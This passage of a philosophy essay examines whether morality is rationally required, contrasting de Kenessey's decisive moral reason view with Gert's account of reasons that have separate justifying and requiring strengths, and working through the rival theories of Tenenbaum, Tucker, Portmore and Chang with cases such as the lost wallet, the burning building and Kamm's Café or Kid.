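De Kenessey uses this to reinterpret moral rationalism as the claim that what we ought to do limits what morality can require. People usually take rationalism to mean that morality dictates what we ought to do, which suggests that moral reasons are unusually weighty. His reading implies nothing about how moral and non-moral reasons compare in weight, so even an egoist, who thinks that all reasons are reasons of self-interest, could accept it.

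This makes rationalism much easier to defend, but less useful against the thief. We can no longer argue that he is irrational simply because moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. Either he lacks sufficient reason to keep the money, or keeping it isn't wrong, and we can't tell which from rationalism alone. Most of us are more certain that keeping it is wrong, so we will infer that his reasons for keeping it are insufficient. An egoist could accept the same theory and infer that the thief has no duty to return it. In Andrea's case, many people reason as the egoist does, from the strength of her reasons to the absence of a duty.

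Critics of consequentialism often object that it demands too much sacrifice, as Singer's conclusion about poverty seems to. Archer reports that several philosophers think this objection has little force without some form of rationalism or overridingness. If it can be perfectly rational to ignore a moral requirement, a morality that requires us to give away nearly everything we own is less troubling. If rationalism is true, morality requires the sacrifice only if we have decisive reason to make it, so it matters a great deal whether we do.

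If non-moral reasons can cancel duties, they might cancel too many. Suppose that the wallet holds $10,000, that the owner is a billionaire who will hardly notice the loss, and that the finder is deep in debt, so keeping the money would transform his life. Most people wouldn't accept even so large a gain as an excuse for stealing, though they might excuse him from returning the wallet if doing so would cost him $10,000 of his own.

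A rationalist can explain the difference by saying that the finder's gain from theft is a poor reason. Portmore notes that a reason can be defeated without being outweighed. For example, if a man promises his wife not to let work interfere with his healthcare, the promise may nullify his work-related reasons for putting off the dentist. Perhaps the owner's right to the money similarly nullifies the finder's reason to spend it. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how particular moral and non-moral reasons interact, and it doesn't follow from the idea that duties must fit our reasons.

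### What must the moral reasons do on their own?

Even if we ought, all things considered, to do whatever morality requires, not everything we ought to do is a moral requirement. Portmore ought to send his mother flowers, for example, but is obliged only to send a card. We therefore need to know what else makes an act a moral requirement. In de Kenessey's simplified version of Portmore's answer, morality requires an act if it has both the most moral reason and the most reason overall behind it. Thomas Schmidt holds a similar view. De Kenessey calls this the dual-ranking view and thinks it implies duties that we don't have.

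His example is Joan, a recent graduate with two job offers. A publishing company in New York offers the career she has always dreamed of. A consulting firm in Dallas would let her live near her parents in the warm weather she prefers. The publisher has also promised that if she accepts, its 30 employees will spend a day picking up litter on a beach. Suppose that the strengths of her reasons are as follows:

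| Job | Moral reasons | Non-moral reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Consulting | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Joan has more moral reason to publish than to go to Dallas, and more reason overall. So on the dual-ranking view she acts wrongly if she goes to Dallas, and other people may blame her. This seems absurd when only a single day of litter collection is at stake.

De Kenessey instead proposes the decisive moral reason view, on which morality requires an act only if the moral reasons for it are enough on their own to outweigh all the reasons, moral and non-moral, for any alternative. Joan's moral reason to choose publishing has a strength of 1, and her reasons to go to Dallas have a strength of 6, so she has no duty to choose publishing. She still ought to choose it, but mainly for her own sake.

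Schmidt would ask why she isn't required to help the beach, since she would be no worse off overall. De Kenessey answers that she would give up the warm weather and her parents' company, which a fulfilling career outweighs but doesn't replace. When a benefit does replace a loss, he agrees with Schmidt. Suppose you will get $1 million whichever of two buttons you press, but one also sends $100 to Oxfam. The million gives you no reason to press one button rather than the other, so you must press the one that helps Oxfam.

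De Kenessey also has an argument that depends less on reactions to examples. Suppose that Joan gives the beach exactly the weight it deserves but overrates warm weather and being near her parents, counting them as 9 instead of 6, and so goes to Dallas. Her only mistake is about her own interests. On the dual-ranking view, she has acted wrongly even though she cared about morality as much as she should have. On de Kenessey's view, anyone who does wrong without an excuse must have given moral reasons too little weight, either in their thinking or in their motivation, because the right weight would have been enough to make them act rightly. This would also explain why such a person deserves blame.

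That explanation is the main attraction of the view, and it fits the thief well. If returning the wallet would give him satisfaction, that might help to make returning it the sensible choice, but it can't help to make it his duty. If he has a duty to return it, that is because the owner's claim alone outweighs everything in favour of keeping the money. When he keeps it, he gives her claim less weight than it has, and she can blame him for that. De Kenessey doesn't try to show that her claim is that strong. He admits that the argument from blame won't persuade people who already doubt rationalism, and he prefers to remove obstacles to the view.

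On his account, non-moral reasons can make an act morally permissible but never morally required, while moral reasons can do both. He derives this from the definition of a moral requirement, without claiming any deeper difference between reasons. Gert thinks there is a deeper difference, and that it affects which acts are rational as well as which are moral.

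## Can a reason make an act rational without requiring it?

Hardly anyone would call the woman in the fire case irrational for running in to save the child, or for staying on the pavement. Gert wants a theory of reasons that respects both judgements. He thinks most theories don't, because they give each reason a single strength and assume that it is irrational not to do an act once the reasons for it are strong enough.

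Suikkanen (2004), in *Normativity of Reasons*, discusses the example Gert uses most. You can smuggle food and medicine through a war zone to 40 children who would otherwise go hungry and fall ill, but you might die on the way. Taking that risk for nothing would be irrational, but taking it for the children seems rational. Suppose you could instead help 40 children just as much by giving $200 to charity. If you keep the money, people may think you selfish, but they won't think you irrational. So the children's need seems strong enough to make it rational to risk your life, but not strong enough to make it irrational to keep the $200.

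### Why one strength is not enough

On the simplest theory, each reason has one strength, and two options are both rational only if the reasons for them are equally strong. The fire case then leads to an absurd result:

1. The woman may rationally save one child or stay out. So her reason to avoid the burns is as strong as her reason to save one child.
2. If forty children were in the building, and she could save them all at the cost of the same burns, she could still rationally do either. So her reason to avoid the burns is as strong as her reason to save forty children.
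3. So her reason to save one child is as strong as her reason to save forty.

Someone who thinks it would be irrational to let forty children die can use two children instead, since the conclusion would still be false.

A defender of theories that give each reason a single strength could reply that the reasons are only roughly equal. In a long queue, each person can be roughly as tall as the next, although the first is much taller than the last. Similarly, a risk of death could be roughly as important as the children's need, and the children's need roughly as important as $200, without the risk of death being roughly as important as $200. Gert (2003), in *Requiring and justifying*, argues that these theories still commit us to claims about rough equality that are either intransitive or hard to believe.

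A calculation with money shows the difficulty. It is irrational to throw away $100 for nothing, so reasons that differ by $100 are not roughly equal. If the children's need is roughly equal to $200, it counts for less than $300. If the risk of death is roughly equal to the children's need, it counts for less than $400. So if each $100 matters equally to you, it would be irrational to pay $500 to avoid a serious risk of death. A defender could allow a wider margin of rough equality between your own interests and other people's than among your own interests, but would need to explain the difference, and Gert's rivals have proposed several explanations.

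### Justifying and requiring

Gert's solution is to give each reason two strengths. Justifying strength is a reason's power to make an otherwise irrational act rationally permissible. Requiring strength is its power to make an act rationally required when it would otherwise be rational not to do it. Sachs's *Does Rationality Ever Require Immorality?* gives Gert's examples. Risking injury and death is normally irrational, but it becomes permissible if it would save three or four people from severe malnutrition, so their need has justifying strength. It is normally rational not to eat apples, but someone who would die without them is rationally required to eat them, so the danger of death has requiring strength.

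A reason is purely justificatory if it has justifying strength but no requiring strength. Gert thinks altruistic reasons, which concern the good of other people, are purely justificatory or very nearly so. They can make great sacrifices rational, but they can't make it irrational to refuse.

The definitions apply to basic reasons, which don't depend on any further consideration. Money is not a basic reason, because it matters only for what one can do with it. Gert holds that a basic reason has the same justifying strength and the same requiring strength in every situation, and that we can compare it with every other reason on both. He starts with the rationality of acts and defines reasons by the difference they make to it, whereas most philosophers start with reasons and work out from them which acts are rational.

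Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons*, states the rule that connects the two strengths. An act is permissible if the justifying strength of the reasons for it is at least as great as the requiring strength of the reasons for the alternative. If there are several alternatives, the act has to pass this test against each of them, and if no other act passes, it is required. Here are some invented figures for the fire case:

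| Reason | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding severe burns | 100 | 100 |
| Saving one child | 1,000 | 0 |
| Saving forty children | 40,000 | 0 |
| Saving a stranger's hat | 1 | 0 |

When there is one child in the building, the woman's two options compare as follows:

- going in: 1,000 for the child against 100 for the burns, so it is rational
- staying out: 100 for the burns against 0 for the child, so it is rational too

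If there is no child inside, going in has a justifying strength of 0, which is less than 100, so it is irrational to accept the burns. Staying out is the only act that passes the test, so it is required. The same is true if the building contains only a stranger's hat. With forty children inside, she has forty times as much justification for going in as she has with one, but staying out still passes the test, so she may rationally go in or stay out.

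In *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate*, a chapter of *Brute Rationality*, Gert points out that on his theory people need not act on the stronger of two reasons, whether we mean justifying or requiring strength. Saving the child's life has more justifying strength and avoiding the burns has more requiring strength, but the woman may rationally do either.

The two strengths can also differ when only a person's own interests are at stake. Suppose you can pay $400 to avoid a month of annoying knee pain. Depending on the details, it may be rational to pay and also rational to put up with the pain. Perhaps your reason to avoid the pain has a justifying strength of 10 and a requiring strength of 6, while your reason to keep the $400 has strengths of 9 and 5. Paying passes the test because 10 exceeds 5, and keeping the money passes because 9 exceeds 6. If the treatment cost only $1, your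 reason to keep the dollar would have far less justifying strength than 6, and it would be irrational to refuse the treatment. If the two strengths of each reason were always equal, both options would be rational only in an exact tie, which a small discount would break.

### Reasons that do not require

Gert mainly argues against what he calls the requirement view, on which every reason is a rational requirement unless opposing reasons of at least equal strength cancel it. Portmore defines a normative reason as a fact that will make an action what one ought to do unless something defeats it. This definition amounts to the requirement view if "ought" means "is rationally required to".

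In *Practical rationality, morality, and purely justificatory reasons*, Gert (2004) holds that however strong the justification for an act becomes, it never follows from that alone that a person is required to do it. The opposing assumption, he explains, often comes from a comparison with belief. A detective with a few clues may be justified in believing that the butler is guilty. As the evidence mounts, the belief becomes more justified, until the detective would be irrational not to hold it. Many philosophers think that reasons for action build up in the same way.

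If the requirement view were true, a rational person would have to give some weight to every reason she knew of, so it would be natural to think that every reason must be able to motivate rational people. Gert replies that we should not accept this condition until someone has established the requirement view. He accepts a version of the condition for requiring reasons but not for justifying ones, so on his account a person can be entirely unmoved by other people's needs without being irrational.

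Gert can therefore grant his critics that the owner's loss is a reason for the thief to return the wallet, whatever the thief cares about. If the thief gave up a day's pay to take the wallet back to an owner who badly needed it, her need would make the sacrifice rational, even if he got nothing in return. But it doesn't follow that he would be irrational to keep the money.

### The mirror image in morality

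Gert defends his distinction between justifying and requiring by comparing rationality with morality, where the distinction is familiar. Hurting people is normally wrong. Self-defense can justify hurting an attacker, but a pacifist who doesn't fight back does nothing wrong. Similarly, a customer's consent permits a tattooist to push a needle into his arm but doesn't by itself oblige her to do so. Since some moral considerations justify acts without requiring them, Gert thinks it would be odd if no reasons for action did the same.

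Morality requires a justification for harming others, while rationality requires one for harming oneself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's moral version of the fire case, avoiding the burns has a justifying strength of 500 and a requiring strength of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Going in is morally permissible because the justifying strength of saving the child (100) exceeds the requiring strength of avoiding the burns (5). Staying out is also permissible, because the justifying strength of avoiding the burns (500) exceeds the requiring strength of saving the child (100). If the woman could save the child by making a phone call, the trouble of calling would have hardly any justifying strength, so she would be morally required to call.

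| Domain | Avoiding the burns | Saving the child |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | justifies and requires | justifies, but requires little or nothing |
| Morality | justifies, but requires very little | justifies and requires |

Tucker measures the moral strengths by asking how many hungry children you could feed with the money for a restaurant meal and still be permitted, or required, to eat out. He thinks you are permitted to eat out even if you could feed five, but not required to even if you could feed only one. So the pleasure of the meal is much better at justifying than at requiring. We can ask similar questions about rationality in the fire case. Most people would say it is rational to accept very bad burns for the child. Gert would say it is irrational to refuse only if the burns were no worse than a scratch.

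Tenenbaum (2007), in *Brute Requirements*, is not persuaded by the comparison. Gert supposes that morality is almost entirely about our duties to others. If so, morality by definition excludes requirements to look after ourselves, which explains why self-interest doesn't create moral requirements. Rationality takes account of all our reasons, so nothing similar explains why other people's interests shouldn't create rational requirements. This objection seems right. The comparison shows that a standard for action can have the structure Gert describes, but the evidence that rationality has that structure must come from cases like the fire.

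### What makes an act irrational

Gert also offers a general account of which acts are irrational. An act is objectively irrational, on this account, if it meets two conditions:

- It exposes the agent to a significant risk of pain, disability, early death, or a loss of pleasure or freedom.
- The chance that it will spare anybody such harms, or bring anybody pleasure, ability or freedom, is not enough to compensate for that risk.

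The first condition concerns only the agent, while the second concerns anybody. So a benefit to other people can make a dangerous act rational, but harm to other people can't make a safe act irrational. The thief's act counts as rational because he runs no risk of being caught. Gert's example of a rational wrongdoer is Carlos Menem, the former president of Argentina. In Gert's view, Menem had put so many allies in the courts that he had no realistic prospect of answering for corruption, and we wouldn't call his conduct irrational.

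Gert thinks that someone with coherent preferences can still be irrational. In *Accounting for our actual normative judgments*, another chapter of the book, he takes it as common sense that it is irrational to refuse a medicine that would restore your health and give you a happy life, even if you are indifferent to that. He adds that a strong desire for pain or disability doesn't by itself give anyone any reason to pursue it. A Humean could find nothing wrong with either person if their preferences were consistent. So Gert agrees with the Humean about the coherent thief, but not about people who knowingly ruin their own lives.

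Suikkanen objects that pleasure doesn't always have the same justifying strength. He imagines a sadist who enjoys seeing people in pain. On Gert's account, the sadist's pleasure should help make it rational for other people to hurt themselves, which is hard to believe. Gert could reply that we are reluctant to count this pleasure because we disapprove of it, and that this is a moral reaction rather than a judgement about rationality. The reply is consistent, but most of us would also think it foolish to injure oneself to entertain a sadist.

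Another of Suikkanen's cases is a greater threat to the account. A bystander ignores the pleas of someone drowning in a river, though he could save her by throwing a rope, with no risk and very little effort. Suikkanen thinks we would suspect that something had gone wrong in his mind, not just call him selfish. If so, altruistic reasons have some requiring strength. According to Suikkanen, Gert comes close to accepting this, but answers that their requiring strength is still much smaller than their justifying strength.

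Suppose we give saving one life a requiring strength of 10 instead of 0. The bystander's reason not to throw the rope is the effort, which might have a justifying strength of 1, so he is irrational not to throw it. The woman in the fire case has a reason with a justifying strength of 100, so she may still stay out. But if requiring strengths add up, saving forty children has a requiring strength of 400, and she would be irrational to let them die. Gert would then have to deny that the strengths add up, or accept that refusing to help becomes irrational when enough lives are at stake.

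A small requiring strength would also matter for lost wallets. Suppose a finder threw away a wallet that held only the owner's family photographs to avoid a short walk to her door. He might be irrational, since he gains so little compared with what she loses, while the thief, who gets a lot of cash, might not be.

### What virtually everyone would think

To support his list of harms, Gert appeals to people's reactions. He proposes that an act is objectively irrational if virtually everyone would regard it as irrational once fully informed about its significant consequences. This is a response-dependent account, like the theory that a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in good light. Gert thinks this account and his list classify the same acts as irrational, but only because people happen to react this way to the harms on the list.

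Gert also says that to regard an act as irrational is to see no consequence of it, and to believe there is none, that could allow someone sincerely to advise another person to do it. Nobody could sincerely advise a friend to walk into a fire for nothing. But people could sincerely advise a friend to let his own family suffer for the sake of strangers, and Gert cites Peter Singer as someone who has recommended this. So the sacrifice is not irrational, even if most people would never make it.

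In a review of Gert's book, the philosopher Christian Miller objects that this test doesn't exclude anything. A person with a severe mental illness or a depraved character might sincerely advise somebody to commit genocide. So for any act, everyone can see consequences that could allow *someone* to advise it. It follows that nobody regards any act as irrational, and that no act is irrational. Limiting the test to advisers who meet some standard of rationality would require us to already have an account of what is rational. Miller adds that Gert doesn't explain what full information consists of, although philosophers who use the idea disagree about it.

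Gert could reply that advisers have to care about the person they advise, which would exclude the depraved adviser. In discussing Singer, he does ask what "someone concerned for the agent" could recommend. But he also writes that it doesn't matter whether the adviser is a friend. And if an adviser sincerely believes that suffering is good for people, Gert can exclude him only by insisting that suffering is a harm. He may be willing to do that, since his 2012 book *Normative Bedrock* takes two concepts as basic, irrationality and harm, according to Schueler's review.

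Sachs objects to the connection between rationality and advice. We often expect advisers to give special weight to what matters to us. A friend might advise you to keep your $200 because she is thinking mainly of you. Sachs holds that we should settle what a person ought to do, in the final sense, without giving anyone's interests extra weight. If he is right, altruistic reasons look optional only because Gert relies on advice from people who favor the agent.

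This is a good reason not to rest the whole theory on advice. But if we weighed everyone's interests impartially, the child's life would count for more than the burns, and the woman would be irrational to stay on the pavement. Sachs avoids this conclusion by arguing that moral and non-moral reasons are never comparable in strength. This is a rival explanation of the judgements Gert started from.

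### Irrational acts and irrational people

Objective irrationality depends on an act's actual consequences. The woman who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin does something objectively irrational, though nothing is wrong with her mind. Gert therefore defines subjective irrationality separately. An act is subjectively irrational if it comes from a state that normally makes the agent more likely to do objectively irrational things, and that does so by affecting how she forms intentions in response to what she perceives and believes. Tenenbaum explains that the second condition excludes problems such as blindness and clumsiness, which can also lead people into harm. Gert's example is a man who jumps off a roof because he believes he can fly. He doesn't expect to be hurt, but Gert counts the jump as subjectively irrational because the man *should* believe that he will be.

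Miller thinks that this "should" belongs to objective rationality. In his view, people are subjectively rational when they respond to what they take to be reasons. Suppose a woman has a harmless desire that she regards as alien to her. If she gives in to it, she may be subjectively irrational, even though the desire doesn't normally lead to objectively irrational acts. The disagreement is partly about words. Miller's notion is close to coherence, while Gert is trying to describe a mind that works properly. These differ because a person with a delusion can be perfectly coherent.

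Gert's notion matters for his argument that wrongdoing is often rational. Calling someone irrational often casts doubt on whether his mind works well enough for us to hold him responsible. If all wrongdoing were irrational, Gert argues, we would have to doubt whether wrongdoers in general were responsible for what they did. He takes the fact that we hold them responsible as evidence that they are rational. Almost conversely, Portmore infers from the thief's blameworthiness that the thief lacked sufficient reason.

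Suikkanen answers that only subjective irrationality reduces responsibility. A gambler who fails to work out the odds on a bad bet makes a mistake about his reasons, but he is still responsible for the bet. Tenenbaum points to people who drive recklessly or smoke heavily around their children. They endanger themselves, so Gert's account could well count them as irrational, yet we hold them fully responsible for the harm they do to others. Tenenbaum also notes that Gert grants that the argument from responsibility is inconclusive. These replies seem right. The thief's responsibility is good evidence that his mind works properly, but it doesn't show that he had sufficient reason to keep the money.

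### Rational saints and rational thieves

On Gert's theory, the finder who returns the wallet and the finder who keeps it are both rational, although only the first does what morality requires. This is a form of the view Dorsey calls Permission. On this view, morality and rationality are separate standards, but a person never has to be irrational to be moral.

Gert later used this position against James Sterba, who argues that morality is rationally required. Gert replies that Sterba has at most shown that morality is rationally preferable to an extreme egoism and to one form of altruism. He says Sterba has not ruled out the view that altruistic reasons can justify sacrifices but don't require us to give up our interests, as morality sometimes does. This view is harder to attack than egoism because its defenders don't have to deny that the owner's loss matters.

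Whether moral action is always rational on Gert's account depends on what morality requires. If morality demands great sacrifices only when they bring comparable benefits to someone, acting morally will always be rational. But suppose a woman can save her own life by telling a lie that harms nobody. If there were an absolute duty not to lie, she would have to die without benefiting anyone, and on Gert's account it would be irrational to do her duty. Gert could say that this is a reason to doubt that the duty exists. That is plausible, but then we need assumptions about what morality requires, as well as an account of rationality, to show that moral action is never irrational.

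Suikkanen finds it strange that a large class of acts should be both rational and immoral. He argues that if people approve of acts they call rational, they would be recommending and condemning the same acts, and that if they are merely indifferent to them, there would be little point in calling acts rational. But the word "legal" is useful even though we don't recommend everything we call legal, and nobody is puzzled by an act that is legal and immoral. Suikkanen also argues that wrongdoing often harms the wrongdoer by damaging his relationships with people who disapprove, so much of it would be irrational even by Gert's standard. This may be true when other people find out, but nobody will find out about the thief.

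Gert, in *Rationality, Morality, Reasoning and Skill*, compares the kind of rationality most relevant to morality to a talent or skill, and being morally good to having a certain taste or personality. The thief has the skill, since he looks after himself competently, but other people's losses don't move him. We can dislike and blame him for this without finding a mistake in his reasoning. The comparison depends on the distinction between justifying and requiring strength, which Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues "is not in good standing".

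## Do reasons really have two separate strengths?

People usually have several permissible acts to choose from. Right now, for example, you may keep reading, give money to a charity, do the dishes or exercise. Such options also tend to stay permissible when the reasons change slightly. If the woman in the fire case may stay on the pavement, she may still stay there if saving the child would also save a small dog. Gert explains both facts by giving each reason two strengths, but several philosophers think they can explain them without the second.

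The simplest theory with one strength, which already failed in the fire case, lets you choose between two acts only when the reasons for them are equally strong. If each side has a strength of 5, you may do either. If one side rises to 5.001, you must do what it favours, so the dog would make the rescue a duty. Ties would also be rare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the reasons for reading, washing up and exercising are unlikely to be exactly equal.

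Someone could instead reject the evidence and insist that we must always do what is best. Tucker accepts that such a person doesn't need a second strength. His case for a second strength assumes that our ordinary judgements about what is permissible are roughly right. Most of his examples are about moral permission, whereas Gert is mainly concerned with rationality.

### Parity

Ruth Chang denies that there are only three ways for two things to compare. Her fourth relation, parity, holds when neither is better and they are not exactly equal, because the comparison between them is imprecise. Her argument for it can be put in terms of careers:

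1. For a certain student, neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy is better than the other.
2. The same philosophy career with an extra $100 a year is better than the original one.
3. It is still not better than the law career.
4. If the two original careers were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not exactly equal.

Chang argues that we can still compare the careers, so they must be on a par. If reasons can be on a par too, we are often permitted to choose either way, and a small improvement on one side usually doesn't change that.

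Miriam Schoenfield objects that parity conflicts with standard decision theory, in which a rational person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. This seems manageable, since decision theorists can represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions. A more serious difficulty arises when one permissible option is plainly better than another. In *Parity, Moral Options, and the Weights of Reasons*, Tucker adapts an example of Dorsey's in which you can either spend $17,000 on a car that would let you take a more satisfying job, or give the money to a charity that would save about five children's lives with it. Most people would say you may buy the car if you have already given a reasonable amount to charity. But five lives matter far more than a car, so the two options are not on a par.

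If the two acts are on a par, as a defender of parity could insist, it is hard to explain why giving the money away is supererogatory, or beyond the call of duty. A supererogatory act is permissible and morally better than some permissible alternative, but when two acts are on a par, neither is better than the other.

This objection is weaker against a theory of rationality, which is Chang's concern. Chang could say that, all things considered, the woman's burns and the child's life are on a par for the woman, even if the rescue is morally better. But if the woman may also rationally leave forty children in the building, her burns must be on a par with one life and with forty. Parity would have to be very imprecise, though we have no trouble telling that forty lives matter more than one.

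### Choosing among whole courses of action

Portmore explains how more than one act can be permissible without appealing to parity or a second strength. According to a review of his book *Opting for the Best* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his slogan is that you should always perform the best of some set of your options. The choice of set matters. Portmore thinks that we should assess complete courses of action first, and that a single act is permissible if it belongs to a permissible course.

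Suppose a woman wants to play the piano well by the end of the year, which will take 200 hours of practice. Many schedules would get her there, some that include practising tonight and others that include seeing a film tonight and practising tomorrow. If schedules of both kinds are tied for best, she may do either tonight. Portmore calls a reason like hers imperfect, because it supports achieving an end without supporting any particular act that contributes to it.

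This explains well why everyday options are so common, but a slight improvement on one side can still remove them. If the cinema is giving away free drinks tonight, every schedule that includes tonight's film becomes slightly better, and she would have to go. Portmore also accepts that, on his view, there are cases in which whatever you do is impermissible. Suppose you could name any number and save that many lives without giving anything up. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better.

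In *Perform a Justified Option* (2014), Gert replies that rational options still require two strengths and that Portmore's explanation of those options fails. He concedes to Portmore and Tenenbaum that his early work concentrated on choices between two acts and ignored the difference that further alternatives can make. In his war-zone example, it would be irrational to risk your life for the forty children if you could help them just as much by giving $200. Gert has changed his theory to take every available alternative into account.

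The woman also can't put off a rescue until tomorrow, as she could piano practice. Portmore could say that she may stay out because she helps other people enough over the rest of her life. Tucker answers that the problem returns when we compare lives, because a life that includes the rescue would be better than an otherwise similar life without it, yet most people think she may choose either.

### Permissions to disregard reasons

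The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some reasons are about other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that you will consider only what is best for your daughter when you decide how to spend a bonus. The pleasure you would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but your promise is a reason not to act on it. Raz called this kind of reason exclusionary. He also thought there could be exclusionary permissions, which allow a person to disregard a reason without requiring her to.

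Perhaps the woman in the fire case has permission to disregard the child's need. This would explain both why the rescue is better, since the balance of reasons favours it, and why she may stay out. It would also make her option stable, because the dog affects the balance of reasons but not her permission.

The difficulty is explaining when people have such permissions. The woman may not disregard the child's need if she could save the child with a phone call, so her permission seems to depend on the burns. But then the burns do exactly what Gert means by justifying. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, regards "exclusionary permission" as an awkward name for a reason that justifies without requiring. Gert also prefers his own solution, and asks what kind of thing an exclusionary permission is and what justifies it. Tenenbaum replies in *Brute Requirements* that one could ask the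 same questions about a reason with two widely different strengths.

### Two ways of weighing one's own interests

Tenenbaum thinks that other explanations are easier to understand. One is that it is as reasonable to give special weight to your own interests as to weigh everybody's impartially. To see how this would work, suppose that the burns count for 50 and the child's life for 100 on an impartial view, but that the woman may also count her own interests ten times over:

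- impartially, going in is better (100 against 50)
- with extra weight for her own interests, staying out is better (500 against 100)

A person may rationally go into a building to save a child or stay out, since each act is best on some reasonable way of weighing the reasons. This remains true if she could save a dog as well as the child. If there is only a hat in the building, staying out is better on both ways of weighing, so it is irrational to go in.

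We can translate Tenenbaum's version into Gert's terms. The burns have a justifying strength of 500, the most they may reasonably count for, and a requiring strength of 50, the least they may reasonably count for. The child's life has a justifying strength and a requiring strength of 100. The main difference from Gert's theory is that other people's interests always have some requiring strength in Tenenbaum's version. If the woman could carry out a second child without any further burns, it would be irrational on either view to leave him behind. With six children in the building, it would be irrational not to go in, because 600 is more than 500. A larger multiplier would give her more latitude, but enough children would still outweigh the burns. On Gert's theory, if altruistic reasons have no requiring strength, no number of children would make it irrational to stay out.

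Tenenbaum also objects that if reasons have more justifying than requiring strength, people can switch arbitrarily between options. The knee pain example, in which it was rational either to endure the pain or to pay $400 to avoid it, can illustrate this. The pain had a justifying strength of 10 and a requiring strength of 6, and the money had 9 and 5. You pay the $400, which is rational because the pain's justifying strength of 10 is more than the money's requiring strength of 5. Then someone offers you $350 to take the pain back. If $400 has a justifying strength of 9, then $350 has nearly 8, which is more than the pain's requiring strength of 6, so it is rational to accept. You now have the pain again and $50 less than you started with.

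One reply is that the two decisions together form a course of action that nothing justifies, since you would have been better off doing nothing. This seems right, but it relies on Portmore's idea of assessing whole courses of action. Parity theorists need a similar reply, because a person could make the same exchange if the pain were on a par with both sums of money.

### Reasons that only entice

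Jonathan Dancy divides reasons into two kinds. Peremptory reasons lead to an "ought" unless something defeats them. Enticing reasons, such as the fact that a film would be fun, make an act attractive but never something one ought to do. If Dancy is right, one may spend a free evening in many ways because all the reasons involved are enticing, and a better film doesn't create a duty to go to the cinema.

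The child's need is difficult to place in this scheme. It is too serious to be an enticement, and in the phone-call case it clearly leads to an ought. But if it is peremptory, we still need to explain why the woman may refuse to act on it when she would be burned. Enjoyment is also difficult to place. You may spend money on a restaurant meal instead of on feeding hungry children, so an enticing reason can justify not acting on a peremptory one. A theory must say how strong the peremptory reason can be before this stops being true, and that is a measure of the enticing reason's justifying strength. Some enjoyments even seem to require a choice, since a person who knowingly picks the film he would enjoy much less, for no reason, appears to be making a mistake.

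### A scale for each alternative

Philosophers often compare making a choice to weighing on a balance, where whatever pushes one pan down lifts the other by the same amount. On this picture, a reason would do as much to rule out the alternative as to permit the act. To separate these effects, Tucker gives each option its own scale. Its pans hold the two quantities that his rule for permissible acts compares, the justifying strength of the reasons for that option and the requiring strength of the reasons for an alternative. He also works with a simplified version, Dual Scale, that never needs more than two scales, however many options there are.

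In one of Tucker's examples, a soldier called Liv can throw herself on a grenade to save five others. Morally, the five lives have 500 units of each strength, while her own life has a justifying strength of 1,000 and a requiring strength of 0. The two scales show:

- throwing herself on the grenade: 500 against 0, so it is permissible
- staying safe: 1,000 against 500, so it is permissible too

If she could save them without any danger, she would have no reason not to, so she would have to save them.

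The model also explains a puzzle about the car. You may buy it instead of saving five lives. Tucker thinks that you may also beat up an innocent man called Jerry if that is the only way to save five lives. But you may not beat Jerry up to get a car. If permission worked like "taller than", the first two judgements would imply that you may. Tucker uses these figures:

| Reason | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
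|---|---|---|
| Getting the car | 300 | 0 |
| Saving five lives | 500 | 250 |
| Respecting Jerry's right | 400 | 400 |

The car beats the five lives because 300 is more than 250, and the lives beat Jerry's right because 500 is more than 400. But the car loses to Jerry's right because 300 is less than 400. Tucker compares this to a card game in which one hand beats another if its best card is at least as high as the other's worst. A hand with a 6 and a 2 beats one with a 10 and a 5, which beats a pair of 8s, but the 6 and the 2 don't beat the 8s. The cards are ranked in the usual way, and the pattern arises because each contest compares a different pair of numbers.

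### The café and the burning building

Frances Kamm's Café or Kid case shows why the comparisons have to be made pair by pair. You have promised to meet a friend at a café. On the way, you see a child in a burning building, and you will be severely burned if you save him. You can save the child, go to the café, or stand and watch.

If you could save the child without being burned, you would be required to break your promise to do it, so the child's life outweighs the promise. If you had made no promise, you would be allowed to stand and watch rather than be burned, so avoiding the burns is enough to justify not saving the child. Nobody thinks you may break your promise in order to stand and watch, even though it might seem to follow that avoiding the burns also justifies breaking the promise, since the promise matters less than the child's life.

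This is because watching spares you the burns only compared with rescuing the child. You wouldn't be burned at the café either, so you have no reason to watch rather than go there. Suppose the moral justifying and requiring strengths are 500 and 5 for avoiding the burns, 100 and 100 for saving the child, and 25 and 25 for keeping the promise. The table below lists the justifying strength for each option first and the requiring strength for the alternative second.

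| Option | Against watching | Against saving the child | Against the café | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | | 500 against 100 | 0 against 25 | wrong |
| Save the child | 100 against 5 | | 100 against 30 | permissible |
| Go to the café | 25 against 0 | 525 against 100 | | permissible |

The figures are 525 and 30 because going to the café both keeps the promise and avoids the burns. Watching beats the rescue but loses to the café, and one loss is enough to make it wrong. If we gave watching a fixed strength of 500 against every alternative, it would count as permissible.

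Stephen White thinks it is too demanding to require an act to pass a test against every alternative. Whenever you buy something for yourself, you could have used the money to relieve severe poverty, so you would have to justify the purchase against the suffering you could have prevented. Defenders of two strengths can answer that the justification is often easy to give, because a person's own interests have so much justifying strength. But they would still have to accept that you owe a justification each time.

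### The free upgrade

Small improvements cause trouble for the two-strength theory as well. Garrett Cullity and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that no consistent set of strengths fits our judgements about them. Suppose you can save five lives, save those five and one more, get a car, or get the same car with a free upgrade. It seems that:

1. You may save five lives instead of getting the upgraded car. So saving five has at least as much justifying strength as the upgraded car has requiring strength.
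2. You may not choose the basic car over the upgraded one. So the upgraded car has more requiring strength than the basic car has justifying strength.
3. From 1 and 2, saving five has more justifying strength than the basic car.
4. You may get the basic car instead of saving six lives. So the basic car has at least as much justifying strength as saving six has requiring strength.
5. You may not save five lives when you could just as easily save six. So saving six has more requiring strength than saving five has justifying strength.
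6. From 4 and 5, the basic car has more justifying strength than saving five.

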